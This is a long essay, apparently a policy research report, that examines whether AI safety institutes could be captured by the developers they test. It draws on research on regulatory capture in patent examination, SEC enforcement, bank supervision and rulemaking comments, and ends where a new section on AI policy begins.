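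Tough tests that show off an evaluator's skill don't always meet the public's needs, though. An evaluator who wants to impress employers may spend a month on an ingenious attack that only a few experts could carry out, and skip the dull work of checking whether last year's flaw still exists. She may also make the tests so complicated that developers have to hire her to explain them.

### A shared outlook

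Cultural capture can affect even an evaluator who has no interest in money or a new job. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes three mechanisms (identity, status and relationships), each of which can work without the others.

Identity matters because people trust those they regard as members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants sorted into meaningless groups gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. In another, the army randomly assigned trainees on a Swiss military course to platoons, and they trusted members of their own platoon more than trainees in other platoons.

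Kwak thinks American bank regulators came to identify with bankers in a similar way. Many people moved between the two professions, and before 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task. That year, staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. One of the bank's executives mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

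Status gives people influence because others defer to them. In one experiment, researchers gave participants a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars", in effect at random. Other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game, although the game had nothing to do with trivia. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel-winning economists. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use complex statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. An official who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between crude old rules that everyone knew were wrong and new methods that famous economists endorsed. She might reasonably have trusted the economists, but agreeing with them also made her look sophisticated.

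Relationships matter because people care about the opinion of those they see often. One study found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could watch, but only if their shifts overlapped enough for them to keep meeting. Kwak also quotes Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger who left a friendly meeting at the US Treasury with more sympathy for the officials he had met. Waldman wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". (Kwak attended a later meeting of this kind, where the only material benefit was cookies.)

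Industry usually has more opportunities to build relationships with regulators than its critics do. After Congress passed new financial laws in 2010, the chairman of the agency that regulates derivatives such as futures and swaps said that officials had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90% of them with large institutions or corporations. Campaigners had drawn attention to the laws while Congress debated them, but they lacked the staff to keep visiting the agencies that wrote the detailed rules.

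Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it. Testing an AI model fits that description. An evaluator may have studied with a developer's engineers, admire their research and talk to them every day during a test. If they tell her that a worrying result is an artefact of the test, she may believe them more readily than she would believe a stranger with the same evidence.

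Shared identity could also make evaluators stricter. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. People may likewise join an AI safety institute because they think advanced AI is dangerous. A developer's safety researchers may think so too, and an evaluator who identified with them might press for tougher tests than the company's managers wanted. The effect of shared identity therefore depends partly on which people at the developer the evaluator identifies with.

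Cultural capture is also difficult to tell from honest agreement. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of developing the idea was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators acting on their own views about the world. An official who believed in rapid AI development before she met anyone from the industry did not get that belief from them.

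### A record of cooperation

An institute has to persuade politicians every year or so that it deserves its funding. It can easily count the developers that have signed agreements, the models its staff have tested and the joint announcements it has made. Politicians would find it much harder to judge whether the tests were any good. The institute therefore has a reason to keep those counts high, and developers can raise or lower them.

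A developer can offer the institute a signature, a friendly quotation or an absence of complaints. Laffont and Tirole describe companies that cater to an agency's "concern for tranquility" by not criticising its management in public. Kwak quotes a similar suggestion from the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite that officials cooperate with firms because they want to avoid conflict at work. In exchange, the institute may allow more time for corrections, describe a failure as a "learning opportunity" or leave a dispute out of its annual report.

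An institute has the strongest incentive to avoid offending developers when there are few of them. The US institute has announced testing agreements with five, so if one withdrew, the institute would lose a fifth of its partners, and perhaps the one with the most capable model. A food inspectorate that offended one of a city's 5,000 restaurants would lose little. The institute's director might prefer to publish a harsh result but still worry that ten colleagues would lose their jobs if the developer withdrew.

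But if every model passes and every developer is satisfied, a legislator may ask why taxpayers are paying for the tests. A serious flaw that the institute found and the developer then fixed is probably the best evidence to show a legislative committee. This gives the institute a reason to look hard for flaws, as long as it can tell the committee about them. It has less reason to pursue a flaw that the developer refuses to fix, because reporting it would reveal both the danger and the institute's inability to do anything about it.

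The channel also weakens when the politicians who control the budget distrust developers. They might take an AI company's public complaint as evidence that the institute was doing its job.

### Is AI especially prone to capture?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Drawing on his article, Dickinson (2026) gives three reasons for this in *Law Proofing the Future*: innovation is rapid, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Dickinson, a legal scholar, thinks existing general laws can deal with most new technology, so he has his own reasons to welcome Metcalf's argument.

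A developer can gain influence over an institute when models improve quickly, because the institute has to keep replacing its tests and may need the developer's help to know what to test next. The developer also knows more about its models than the institute does, which makes its objections hard to check. A few companies hold most of the resources, so they control most of the access to models, offer many of the best-paid jobs and can afford to send experts to every meeting.

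Metcalf's conclusion does not directly apply to weak testing, however. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and one of the main dangers under that definition is regulation that keeps competitors out. An institute that tests a developer leniently may not enrich anyone through regulation, because it does not regulate. His reasons explain why an institute would find a developer hard to resist, but they do not show that the developer wants weak tests.

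The main reason to doubt that developers soften the institute's tests is that they also gain from a credible tester. Suppose half of all new models are safe. If a strict test passes every safe model and 10% of unsafe ones, about 91% of the models that pass are safe. If a soft test passes every safe model and 80% of unsafe ones, only about 56% of the models that pass are safe, barely more than the 50% among untested models. A hospital choosing a model should pay attention to the strict test and nearly ignore the soft one. A developer that has spent heavily on safeguards would lose by softening the test, because its customers could no longer tell its model from a careless rival's.

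This works only if the hospital can tell which test the institute used. If it cannot, a developer does best when the institute has a reputation for strictness but quietly makes an exception for that developer's model. Every developer has this incentive, and if enough of them act on it, a pass will eventually mean very little. A careful developer would then have good reason to want the institute to publish its methods and any failing results, including the developer's own.

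## What would show that weak oversight is the result of capture?

Developers can soften an institute's tests and sometimes have reason to, but this doesn't prove that they did. An institute might also be weak because it is underfunded, badly run or under orders from a minister. Anyone who alleges capture has to rule out these other causes and connect the weakness to something the industry did.

### The standard of proof

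In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that a claim of capture should establish three things: what the public interest required, that policy moved from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. Carpenter's chapter, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, examines how difficult it is to meet such a standard.

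The account of the public interest has to be specific enough that someone could show it is wrong. "The institute should protect the public" is too vague, because an official could defend nearly any decision that way. "The institute should publish every flaw that helps a beginner attack a computer network" is specific enough to argue about, since publishing a flaw before the developer fixes it might help attackers. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as the benchmark. But as of mid-2026, Congress had not established the US institute in law, so a critic would have to use a weaker benchmark, such as the institute's official mission or testing procedures. If industry had shaped those, an institute could follow them and still be captured.

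To show that industry pressure changed a policy, a critic has to estimate what officials would have done without it. As the legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, "Lobbying is observable; influence is not." He imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a rule, cutting the industry's costs from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry is better off than if it had kept quiet but worse off than with no rule. If the original rule would have cost far more than it was worth, the public may not have lost anything from the change.

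Evidence of what an industry wanted may prove little about whether it captured its regulator. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. An email in which an AI lobbyist boasted that an institute was "on our side" would have the same weakness.

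Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture: companies must have tried to shape officials' outlook for their own benefit, and the public must have been harmed as a result.

### Why a match with industry's wishes is not enough

The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article made capture a central idea in the study of regulation, recommended inferring a policy's purpose from its effects. If large firms gained from a policy, he would conclude that they had obtained it for that reason. Carpenter and Moss quote another economist, Roger Noll, on the flaw in this method: every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will almost always find some.

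An agency's actions can correlate with what an industry wants even without capture. Officials may be representing voters who happen to agree with the industry, or responding sensibly to real differences between firms.

For example, in 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which limited the space for new stations. Scholars commonly attributed this to the quiet influence of existing broadcasters, but Moss and Carpenter recount that a closer study of the records found no evidence of improper pressure from them. Broadcasters would have had little need to apply any, because every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision as a way to limit costs and protect reception.

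Technical complexity can produce a similar result. The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that officials who need specialised information from companies may make decisions that favour industry even when pursuing the public interest. The public may still be better off than if the government had banned the activity or left it unregulated. An AI safety institute that accepts a developer's explanation of a strange test result may be in this position.

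### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to show that a regulator with no favourites would still treat large, established firms better. The regulator in the model resembles the FDA. It knows how well a new drug works but has to learn how dangerous it is from trial results that arrive over time. Patients who want the drug press for a quick decision, but approving a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation for safety, and a recall would not repair it.

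The regulator approves a drug once its estimated danger falls to a threshold. If the regulator knew the danger exactly, the threshold would be δA, where A is the political payoff from approval and δ is the regulator's discount rate. While it is unsure, it uses a lower threshold, because more trials might reveal a serious problem. The threshold rises towards δA as the regulator learns more, so less uncertainty means quicker approval on average.

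Large firms benefit because the regulator knows them better. Some firms make safer products than others, and the regulator learns something about a firm from each of its submissions. In the model, the variance measuring the regulator's uncertainty about a firm starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + M) after M approved products, if the firm has no other applications pending. A firm with nine approved drugs has a variance of 0.1, so the regulator has less to learn by delaying its tenth.

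This advantage can outweigh a below-average safety record. Suppose two drugs have identical trial results, but one comes from an unknown firm and the other from a familiar firm with a slightly worse safety record than average. The regulator may approve the familiar firm's drug faster, provided the firm's record isn't too bad and the review is fairly short.

Firms that are first to treat a disease have another advantage, and these tend to be large firms because entering a new market is expensive. The payoff from approving a drug depends on how many patients it would cure who have no treatment yet. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures 40% of the patients who take it. The first drug would cure 400 people. The second would cure 40% of the remaining 600, or 240, and the third only 144. Patients therefore press less hard for each new drug, and the biggest drop comes after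 the first. A second drug that cured 50% of patients would be better than the first, but it would add only 300 cures and could still face a longer review. (This leaves out drugs still in development, which Carpenter's model includes.)

Delay also favours large firms, because a few extra months of review may be fatal for a start-up with one product but only an annoyance for a company with fifty.

Capture can add to these neutral advantages, and Carpenter doesn't conclude that it is rare. If the first firm had enough political clout to double the payoff from approving its drug, its lead over the second would grow from 160 to 560.

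He also explains how to tell the two apart. If familiarity accounts for large firms' advantage, much or all of it should disappear when researchers compare firms with the same number of past submissions. A firm's safety record should also affect its approval times, which capture theory does not predict. And the advantage of being first should depend on how well patients are organised rather than on how well companies are organised.

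AI safety institutes do not approve models, so Carpenter's result about early drugs doesn't transfer easily, but his result about familiarity might. If an institute has tested eight of OpenAI's models and none from a start-up, it may test OpenAI's ninth faster and with fewer questions than the start-up's first. The start-up could reasonably suspect favouritism, but it would have a better case if the institute still treated it more harshly after testing eight of the start-up's models.

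### Other reasons for a weak institute

An institute without enough money should cut back wherever tests are expensive. It might drop a costly biology test that a developer liked and keep a cheap cybersecurity test that the developer hated. If it dropped only the tests that embarrassed developers, poverty would be a poor explanation. More money should also lead to better tests. (Poverty that developers had lobbied for would be another matter.)

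An institute may also be weak because no statute gives it powers. In that case, it should still do whatever it can without one, such as describing a flaw plainly and urging the developer to fix it. The missing statute doesn't explain why an institute that is free to publish a serious finding would keep it private after the developer complains.

Political control should affect all developers at once and change when the government does. The most revealing cases are disagreements between politicians and developers. If a president wants silence and a developer wants its good results published, a politically controlled institute will stay silent.

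Politicians can also make an agency look captured by giving it conflicting aims. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore drilling regulator that became a symbol of capture after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Industry did influence the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, who favoured industry and had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. The US institute has a similar problem because officials have told it both to test American companies' models and to protect those companies from burdensome foreign rules.

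Evaluators with honest technical doubts can be expected to raise them before the developer objects, to want more tests, and to doubt reassuring results as readily as alarming ones. If an institute repeats a test three times when a model does badly but never when it does well, something other than scientific caution is influencing its decisions, even if nobody intended it.

Finally, officials may disagree with their critics about what is in the public interest. An official might think that hospitals need a powerful model quickly to defend their networks, and that this need outweighs the risk from a flaw. If capture didn't produce this view, it should predate her dealings with the developer, and she should hold to it even when it hurts the developer, for instance by supporting the early release of a rival's model.

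Weak oversight can also result from incompetence, which Coglianese lists with laziness and shortsightedness among the causes of bad policy that people mistake for capture. An incompetent institute would likely make some mistakes that help the developer and others that harm it, such as reporting a flaw that doesn't exist.

### A flaw and an unchanged model

Suppose an institute finds that a short prompt makes a model write working malware, and the developer releases the model unchanged three weeks later. Any evidence of capture would come from how the institute handled its finding, not from the release alone, which the institute could not have stopped.

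| Explanation | Drafts of the report | Meetings | Publication | Later cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Wording softens without new evidence | Developer presses for the change | Flaw is missing or vague | Findings soften again when developers object |
| No money | Draft notes that staff could not finish the tests | Managers discuss staff and computing costs | Reports on all models are late or thin | Tests improve when the budget grows |
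| No statute | Finding stays severe | Staff urge a repair and the developer refuses | Full finding appears, if the institute may publish it | Developers ignore findings until the law changes |
| Political control | Work stops or changes after an order | Politicians give the order | Silence covers all developers, even those who want publicity | Policy changes with the government |
| Honest technical doubt | Doubts come before the developer's objections | Experts argue about methods | Finding appears with its uncertainty | Good results get the same scrutiny as bad ones |
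| A different view of the public interest | Finding stays severe, but officials favour release | Officials give reasons they held before | Officials defend the release openly | The same view sometimes hurts the developer |

Suppose the institute calls the flaw "critical" in its draft of 3 March. The developer's executives meet the institute's director on 8 March, and the institute calls the flaw "moderate" in its draft of 10 March. The change suggests capture, though the developer may have pointed out that the prompt worked only by luck. If so, the institute's files should contain a new test, perhaps one in which the prompt worked in 2 of 50 attempts.

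The case for capture is much stronger if nobody ran a new test and the minutes show that the executives made access to their next model conditional on the rating. The institute's own severity scale would then serve as the benchmark for the public interest, the lower rating would depart from it, and the threat would be deliberate action by the developer. To judge whether the threat caused the change, an investigator could look for a similar flaw in a model whose developer had not objected. If that flaw kept its "critical" rating, the threat probably caused the change. But a single case could satisfy only the two-part test of Wei and colleagues, not Carpenter and Moss's definition.

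Some clues are much stronger evidence of capture than others. Suppose that capture and honest doubt seem equally likely at first, and that a rating would fall after such a meeting in 90% of cases of capture and 60% of cases of honest doubt. Learning that the rating fell raises the probability of capture only from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that 80% of the captured cases would lack a new test, but only 10% of the honest ones. Learning that nobody ran one then raises the probability from 60% to about 92%, assuming the two clues are independent within each kind of case. An investigator should therefore focus more on finding out what happened between the drafts than on counting meetings.

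Weak oversight can have more than one cause. An underfunded institute may rely on a developer's engineers to run its tests, which makes it harder to resist the developer's objections. Carpenter and Moss's standard allows for this because it requires only that the industry caused an appreciable part of the change.

### Is the standard too strict?

In *Corralling Capture* (2013), the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom argues that people use the term "capture" far too loosely. Someone who alleges capture has to know what regulation in the public interest would have looked like, but almost any policy can sound public-spirited. Engstrom found little solid evidence even for traditional capture, in which well-organised groups beat the unorganised public, since the organised groups often lose. He thinks cultural capture is hard to distinguish from the ordinary competition of ideas.

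Loose claims of capture also do damage. Engstrom worries that constant talk of captured agencies weakens people's faith in government. Coglianese notes that the left tends to see capture in weak laws and the right in strict ones, and that no index ranks American agencies by how captured they are.

The main objection to a strict standard is that it will miss real cases, because influence often leaves no record. Carpenter and Moss accept that theirs may, but think false accusations are currently much more common. Engstrom suggests that scholars may have looked for capture in the wrong place. When an American agency writes a general rule, it usually has to announce its plans and let outsiders comment. It can decide an individual case, or decline to act on one, with much less scrutiny.

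The Department of Justice chooses which whistleblowers' fraud lawsuits to join. These lawsuits recovered $3 billion in 2011, yet even Congress had no overall picture of the department's choices until Engstrom assembled a large dataset. This shows that important decisions can stay hidden, but it doesn't show that the department was captured. An AI safety institute's work consists largely of decisions that can stay hidden in the same way, such as how long to run a test and how to word a finding. A lack of evidence of capture is therefore only weak evidence that the institute is independent.

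Better records would not reveal every case of capture. If a director softens a report because she expects the developer to object, investigators will find no threat or request, and perhaps no earlier draft.

The amount of proof someone needs should depend on what they plan to do with the answer. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to act on inconclusive evidence. In his ProMarket article, Carpenter supports a proposal to have inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American federal agencies, look for capture, because they have the tools to trace industry influence. A 60% chance of capture would justify an inspector's demand for an institute's drafts and test logs, but it wouldn't justify abolishing the institute.

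## What have measurements in established agencies found?

Regulatory capture is easier to study in older agencies because their officials make thousands of similar decisions. Researchers can compare how one official treats different companies, or how different officials treat the same company. An investigator who finds one softened report has to guess what the official would have written if the developer had said nothing.

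### Do officials favour their future employers?

The best evidence that officials favor firms they hope to join comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many examiners join straight from university and leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. The cover sheet of their correspondence names both the examiner and the law firm, so an examiner who hopes to join a firm knows when she is judging its work.

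Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, tested whether patent examiners grant more patents to the firms that later hire them. They matched 1.02 million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them, and matched those examiners to lists of registered patent lawyers and agents. In their strictest analysis, they compared each examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on other firms' applications, adjusting for how often each firm usually succeeded. The future employer's chance of a patent was 8.5 percentage points higher. In looser comparisons, the gap was as high as 11.9 points. An examiner who would normally grant 65 of 100 applications would grant about 74 to 77 of 100 from her future employer.

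The strictest comparison is between decisions by the same examiner, so an examiner who is generous to everyone cannot produce this gap. The office distributes applications more or less at random within specialist teams, so examiners also cannot produce it by picking out a favourite firm's easiest cases.

There is still an innocent explanation. An examiner might happen to receive good applications from a firm, approve them on their merits and decide that the firm would be a good place to work. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that this story would not predict:

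- Examiners were also generous to firms that might have hired them but didn't. Other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer had an advantage of about 5 points.
- The favouritism followed the job market. It averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were also more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

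The public seems to have lost something too. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of patent quality. They were also broader. Negotiation with an examiner normally adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, which narrows what the owner controls, but future employers had to add 12 to 14 fewer words.

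The study's main weakness as proof of capture is that it reveals more about the examiners than about the firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding, or ordinary reluctance to annoy a potential employer, would leave the same pattern as an explicit bargain. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires deliberate action by the industry, and a law firm that merely hires capable examiners may not have done anything deliberate to win patents. The study is also a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed as of its 2024 revision.

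Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether lawyers who leave for private law firms are lenient with companies or show off their skill by being tough. The researchers traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case led to criminal proceedings and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

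In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who left for law firms obtained more than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ in how likely their cases were to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the range for this specialisation, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile obtained 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive. Specialist firms apparently hired the lawyers who had been toughest on companies like their clients.

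Some measures did show weaker enforcement when a lawyer bound for a specialist firm worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or joined a firm with many former SEC staff. Personal contacts may be worth more in those jobs, which would fit the theory that officials trade leniency for work. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), also reports both the general toughness and these exceptions.

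The study could not detect whether lawyers did companies a much larger favour by never bringing a case at all, because the SEC does not release data on companies that it investigated but did not charge. As an indirect check, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which a lawyer would have found hard to drop. If lawyers usually did favours by dropping cases, they might have had to choose milder charges in these cases instead. The researchers found no sign of this. Talent could also explain the results, since a gifted lawyer may both win more and get a better job. The results held after the researchers adjusted for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, but these adjustments capture talent only roughly.

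Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had criticised the SEC's revolving door, did not dispute the findings. But he told The New York Times that one study could not track every way the revolving door might affect the agency (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*). Several years later, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still called the research on SEC staff "inconclusive".

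Compulsory reviews would be a better place to look for missing cases, because an official cannot protect a company by never reviewing it. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the SEC must review each company's filings at least once every three years, and that it writes to companies whose disclosures could be improved. The company can then negotiate over what it has to change. An official can still protect a company by writing it a lenient letter.

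The patent and SEC results are compatible because the SEC study tested whether lawyers who leave are tougher in general, while the patent study tested whether an examiner treats one firm better than the rest. Tabakovic and Wollmann's results hint that both can be true of the same person. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received about 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, so their work may have been better except when a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann are cautious about this comparison, but they point to a similar finding by Elisabeth Kempf (2015) that credit rating analysts who later joined firms they rated gave those firms slightly higher ratings, yet were more accurate overall.

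An evaluator at an AI safety institute could likewise be strict with five developers and lenient with a sixth that she hopes to join, and her average strictness would still look high.

### Do more officials leave when enforcement is weak?

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examines when people move between banks and the agencies that supervise them. It uses career histories that more than 35,000 current and former regulators posted on a professional networking website. In a blog post about the study, the economist John Cochrane (2014) noted that about 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulation and industry each year, and that the flow had doubled since the financial crisis.

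Lucca and colleagues compared enforcement across states and found that more officials left bank regulators for industry when enforcement was intense. Arrivals were higher too, and outnumbered departures. We would expect more departures at those times if banks hire officials for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when enforcement is heavy. If officials earned bank jobs by going easy on banks, more of them should leave when enforcement is light. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not fit an exchange of leniency for jobs, and proposed "regulatory schooling" instead, in which officials learn skills that banks later pay for.

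This is weaker evidence against favouritism than it may seem, because the study measures enforcement across whole states and does not link an official's decisions to the bank that later hired her. A state could enforce its rules strictly overall while a few examiners favoured their future employers. The patent study found favouritism because it examined individual decisions. The banking study's sample also leaves out anyone who did not post a career history online.

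If banks hire officials for their knowledge of the rules, officials may profit from complicated rules, whether or not the complexity helps the public. Agencies also lose the people they train, which could weaken them even if no official ever does a bank a favour. Of those who began working in regulation in 1988, 88% were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who began in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The best-educated tended to leave soonest.

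Later work on other industries has found that companies, too, respond to stricter rules. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appoint between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators after a large tightening of regulation (one standard deviation). This finding fits the schooling theory, since a firm facing new rules needs people who understand them, but such a firm also has more reason to want friends at the agency.

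### Two supervisors, one bank

Comparing how often two agencies penalise the firms they supervise can be a very misleading way to judge which is more lenient if firms choose their supervisor. Suppose 100 cautious banks choose a state supervisor and 100 risky banks choose a federal one. Both supervisors are equally strict and would downgrade 5% of cautious banks and 15% of risky ones. The federal supervisor will issue 15 downgrades and the state supervisor 5, so the federal one will look three times as tough.

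American banks do choose their supervisor, because they can seek a licence from either a state or the federal government. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a rule that took effect in the mid-1990s. To reduce paperwork, state and federal supervisors began to take turns examining most state-licensed banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Which supervisor examined a bank next therefore depended on the schedule rather than the bank's health. In the invented example, each supervisor would examine all 200 banks in turn and downgrade about 20 of them, so the false difference would disappear.

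The study used bank examinations from 1996 to 2010. Supervisors rated each bank from 1 (the best) to 5, mostly on the safety of its finances and the quality of its management. Federal supervisors issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, and state supervisors issued the rest. State supervisors issued more than half of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state supervisors was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for a supervisor's own judgement.

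The design shows that state and federal supervisors differed, but not which were right. Later events suggest that the states were too lenient. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues admit that this doesn't settle which supervisors were right, because an economy in which no bank ever got into trouble would probably be taking too few risks. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) says only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, though a year earlier they had stated this as fact.

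Comparing federal and state supervisors as they rotate has other limits. Banks began to tidy their accounts in the two quarters before a federal visit, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. A federal supervisor might also rate a bank harshly because she expected her state successor to be lenient. The Federal Reserve was one of the parties being compared, and two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks when the first version appeared. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), addressed its formal reply to those banks.

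Agarwal and colleagues then asked why state supervisors were more lenient. The strongest factor was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, its supervisors were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. Resources also mattered. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. Measures of public corruption explained little of the difference in leniency.

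State supervisors were more lenient where the legislature had a say in their funding, which might mean that banks applied pressure through legislators, as in an iron triangle. But the effect disappeared when the researchers tested it together with their other explanations.

They also rejected the revolving door as an explanation, because fewer examiners in the lenient states went on to jobs in finance. This is the least convincing part of the study, because the researchers use the same figure to measure the quality of a state's examiners, on the theory that banks hire good ones. If able examiners are both stricter and more employable, their strictness could hide some favouritism towards particular banks. The conclusion had also changed since the first version, in which Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states.

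The effect of bank size is similarly hard to interpret. State supervisors were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards banks one standard deviation larger. Banks pay for state supervision through fees that rise with their assets, so the supervisors may have been protecting their income. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, and either could explain the leniency.

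A rough version of this comparison is possible whenever two AI safety institutes test the same model. If the British institute finds a dangerous flaw and the US institute does not, the difference cannot come from the model, though it might come from a larger token budget. However, no fixed schedule determines which institute tests which model. As long as developers and governments decide which institute gets access, their choice may depend on what they expect that institute to find.

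### Do rules follow business comments?

American agencies usually take comments on a draft rule before they issue the final one, so researchers can compare the two versions. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias toward Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 to see whether the final rules moved towards what business had requested. Only business comments had an important influence on the final rules, and that influence grew with business's share of the comments. Earlier studies had not found this.

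The study includes 1,700 comments but rests on only about 30 agency decisions, because all the comments on a given rule concern the same decision. The comparison also starts too late to detect companies that persuaded officials before they published the draft.

A change that brings a rule closer to what businesses want may also improve it. For example, an agency might extend a deadline because a manufacturer pointed out that meeting it was physically impossible. In a later chapter, *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), Susan Webb Yackee defines capture as outsiders' control of an agency's policy decisions and argues that influence is necessary for capture but does not prove it.

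Newer studies partly confirm the advantage of business. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the president's Office of Management and Budget. Rules were more likely to change during the review if only business groups had lobbied, but not if only public interest groups had. The study covered fifty times as many rules as the 2006 study, so it is better evidence of a difference between the two kinds of group, but it still does not establish that the changes harmed the public.

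Other research suggests that groups besides business can influence rules. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar explained her finding that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of very different organisations. A joint comment from a hospital association, a union and a software company might therefore carry more weight than three letters from AI developers. Researchers have begun to analyse comments on AI policy too, but AI safety institutes rarely publish draft decisions about individual tests for public comment.

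### What each measure can prove

An enforcement rate, such as the number of penalties an agency issues per 100 inspections, is the simplest measure but also the hardest to interpret. If the rate falls by half, the agency may have become more lenient, or companies may have started to obey the rules. To tell which, a researcher needs an independent estimate of how many companies broke the rules and a record of the cases that officials dropped.

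| Measure | What it can prove | Data it needs | Use on a new institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff flows | When officials move to industry and who hires them. Proof of favouritism also requires their decisions. | Career histories, plus decisions linked to named officials | Anyone can count moves now, but a test for favouritism needs hundreds of decisions |
| Differences between supervisors of the same firm | That the supervisors differ, if the firm did not choose between them. It does not show who is right. | Ratings on a common scale and an assignment rule that firms cannot influence | One model tested twice can provide a clue, but a consistent gap needs many |
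| Rule changes after comments | That a rule moved towards what a group wanted. It does not show that the public lost. | Drafts, final versions and all the comments | Possible for published guidelines, but a statistical test needs dozens of them |
| Enforcement rates | That an agency acts more or less often. It does not show why. | All cases, including dropped ones, and an estimate of violations | Not possible where the institute enforces nothing |

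Tests for favouritism towards a future employer require data on the most decisions, because the effect can be fairly small. Suppose an institute normally accepts a developer's request to soften a finding 65% of the time, but 73.5% of the time when the developer later hires the evaluator, the same 8.5-point gap as in the patent study. A researcher would need about 460 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the institute received 20 requests a year, divided equally between the two kinds, collecting enough would take 46 years.

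With small numbers she could detect only blatant favouritism. If the institute softened one of ten findings about ordinary developers and six of ten about future employers, the difference would narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold, though seven of ten would pass it.

An institute could shorten the wait by recording smaller decisions, such as the severity rating of each flaw before and after the developer sees it. With 20 evaluations a year and 20 ratings in each, it would have 400 ratings a year. These would provide less evidence than 400 independent decisions, since the same staff would have made many of them about the same model, but a researcher could start looking for a pattern within a few years.

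## What has research measured in AI policy so far?

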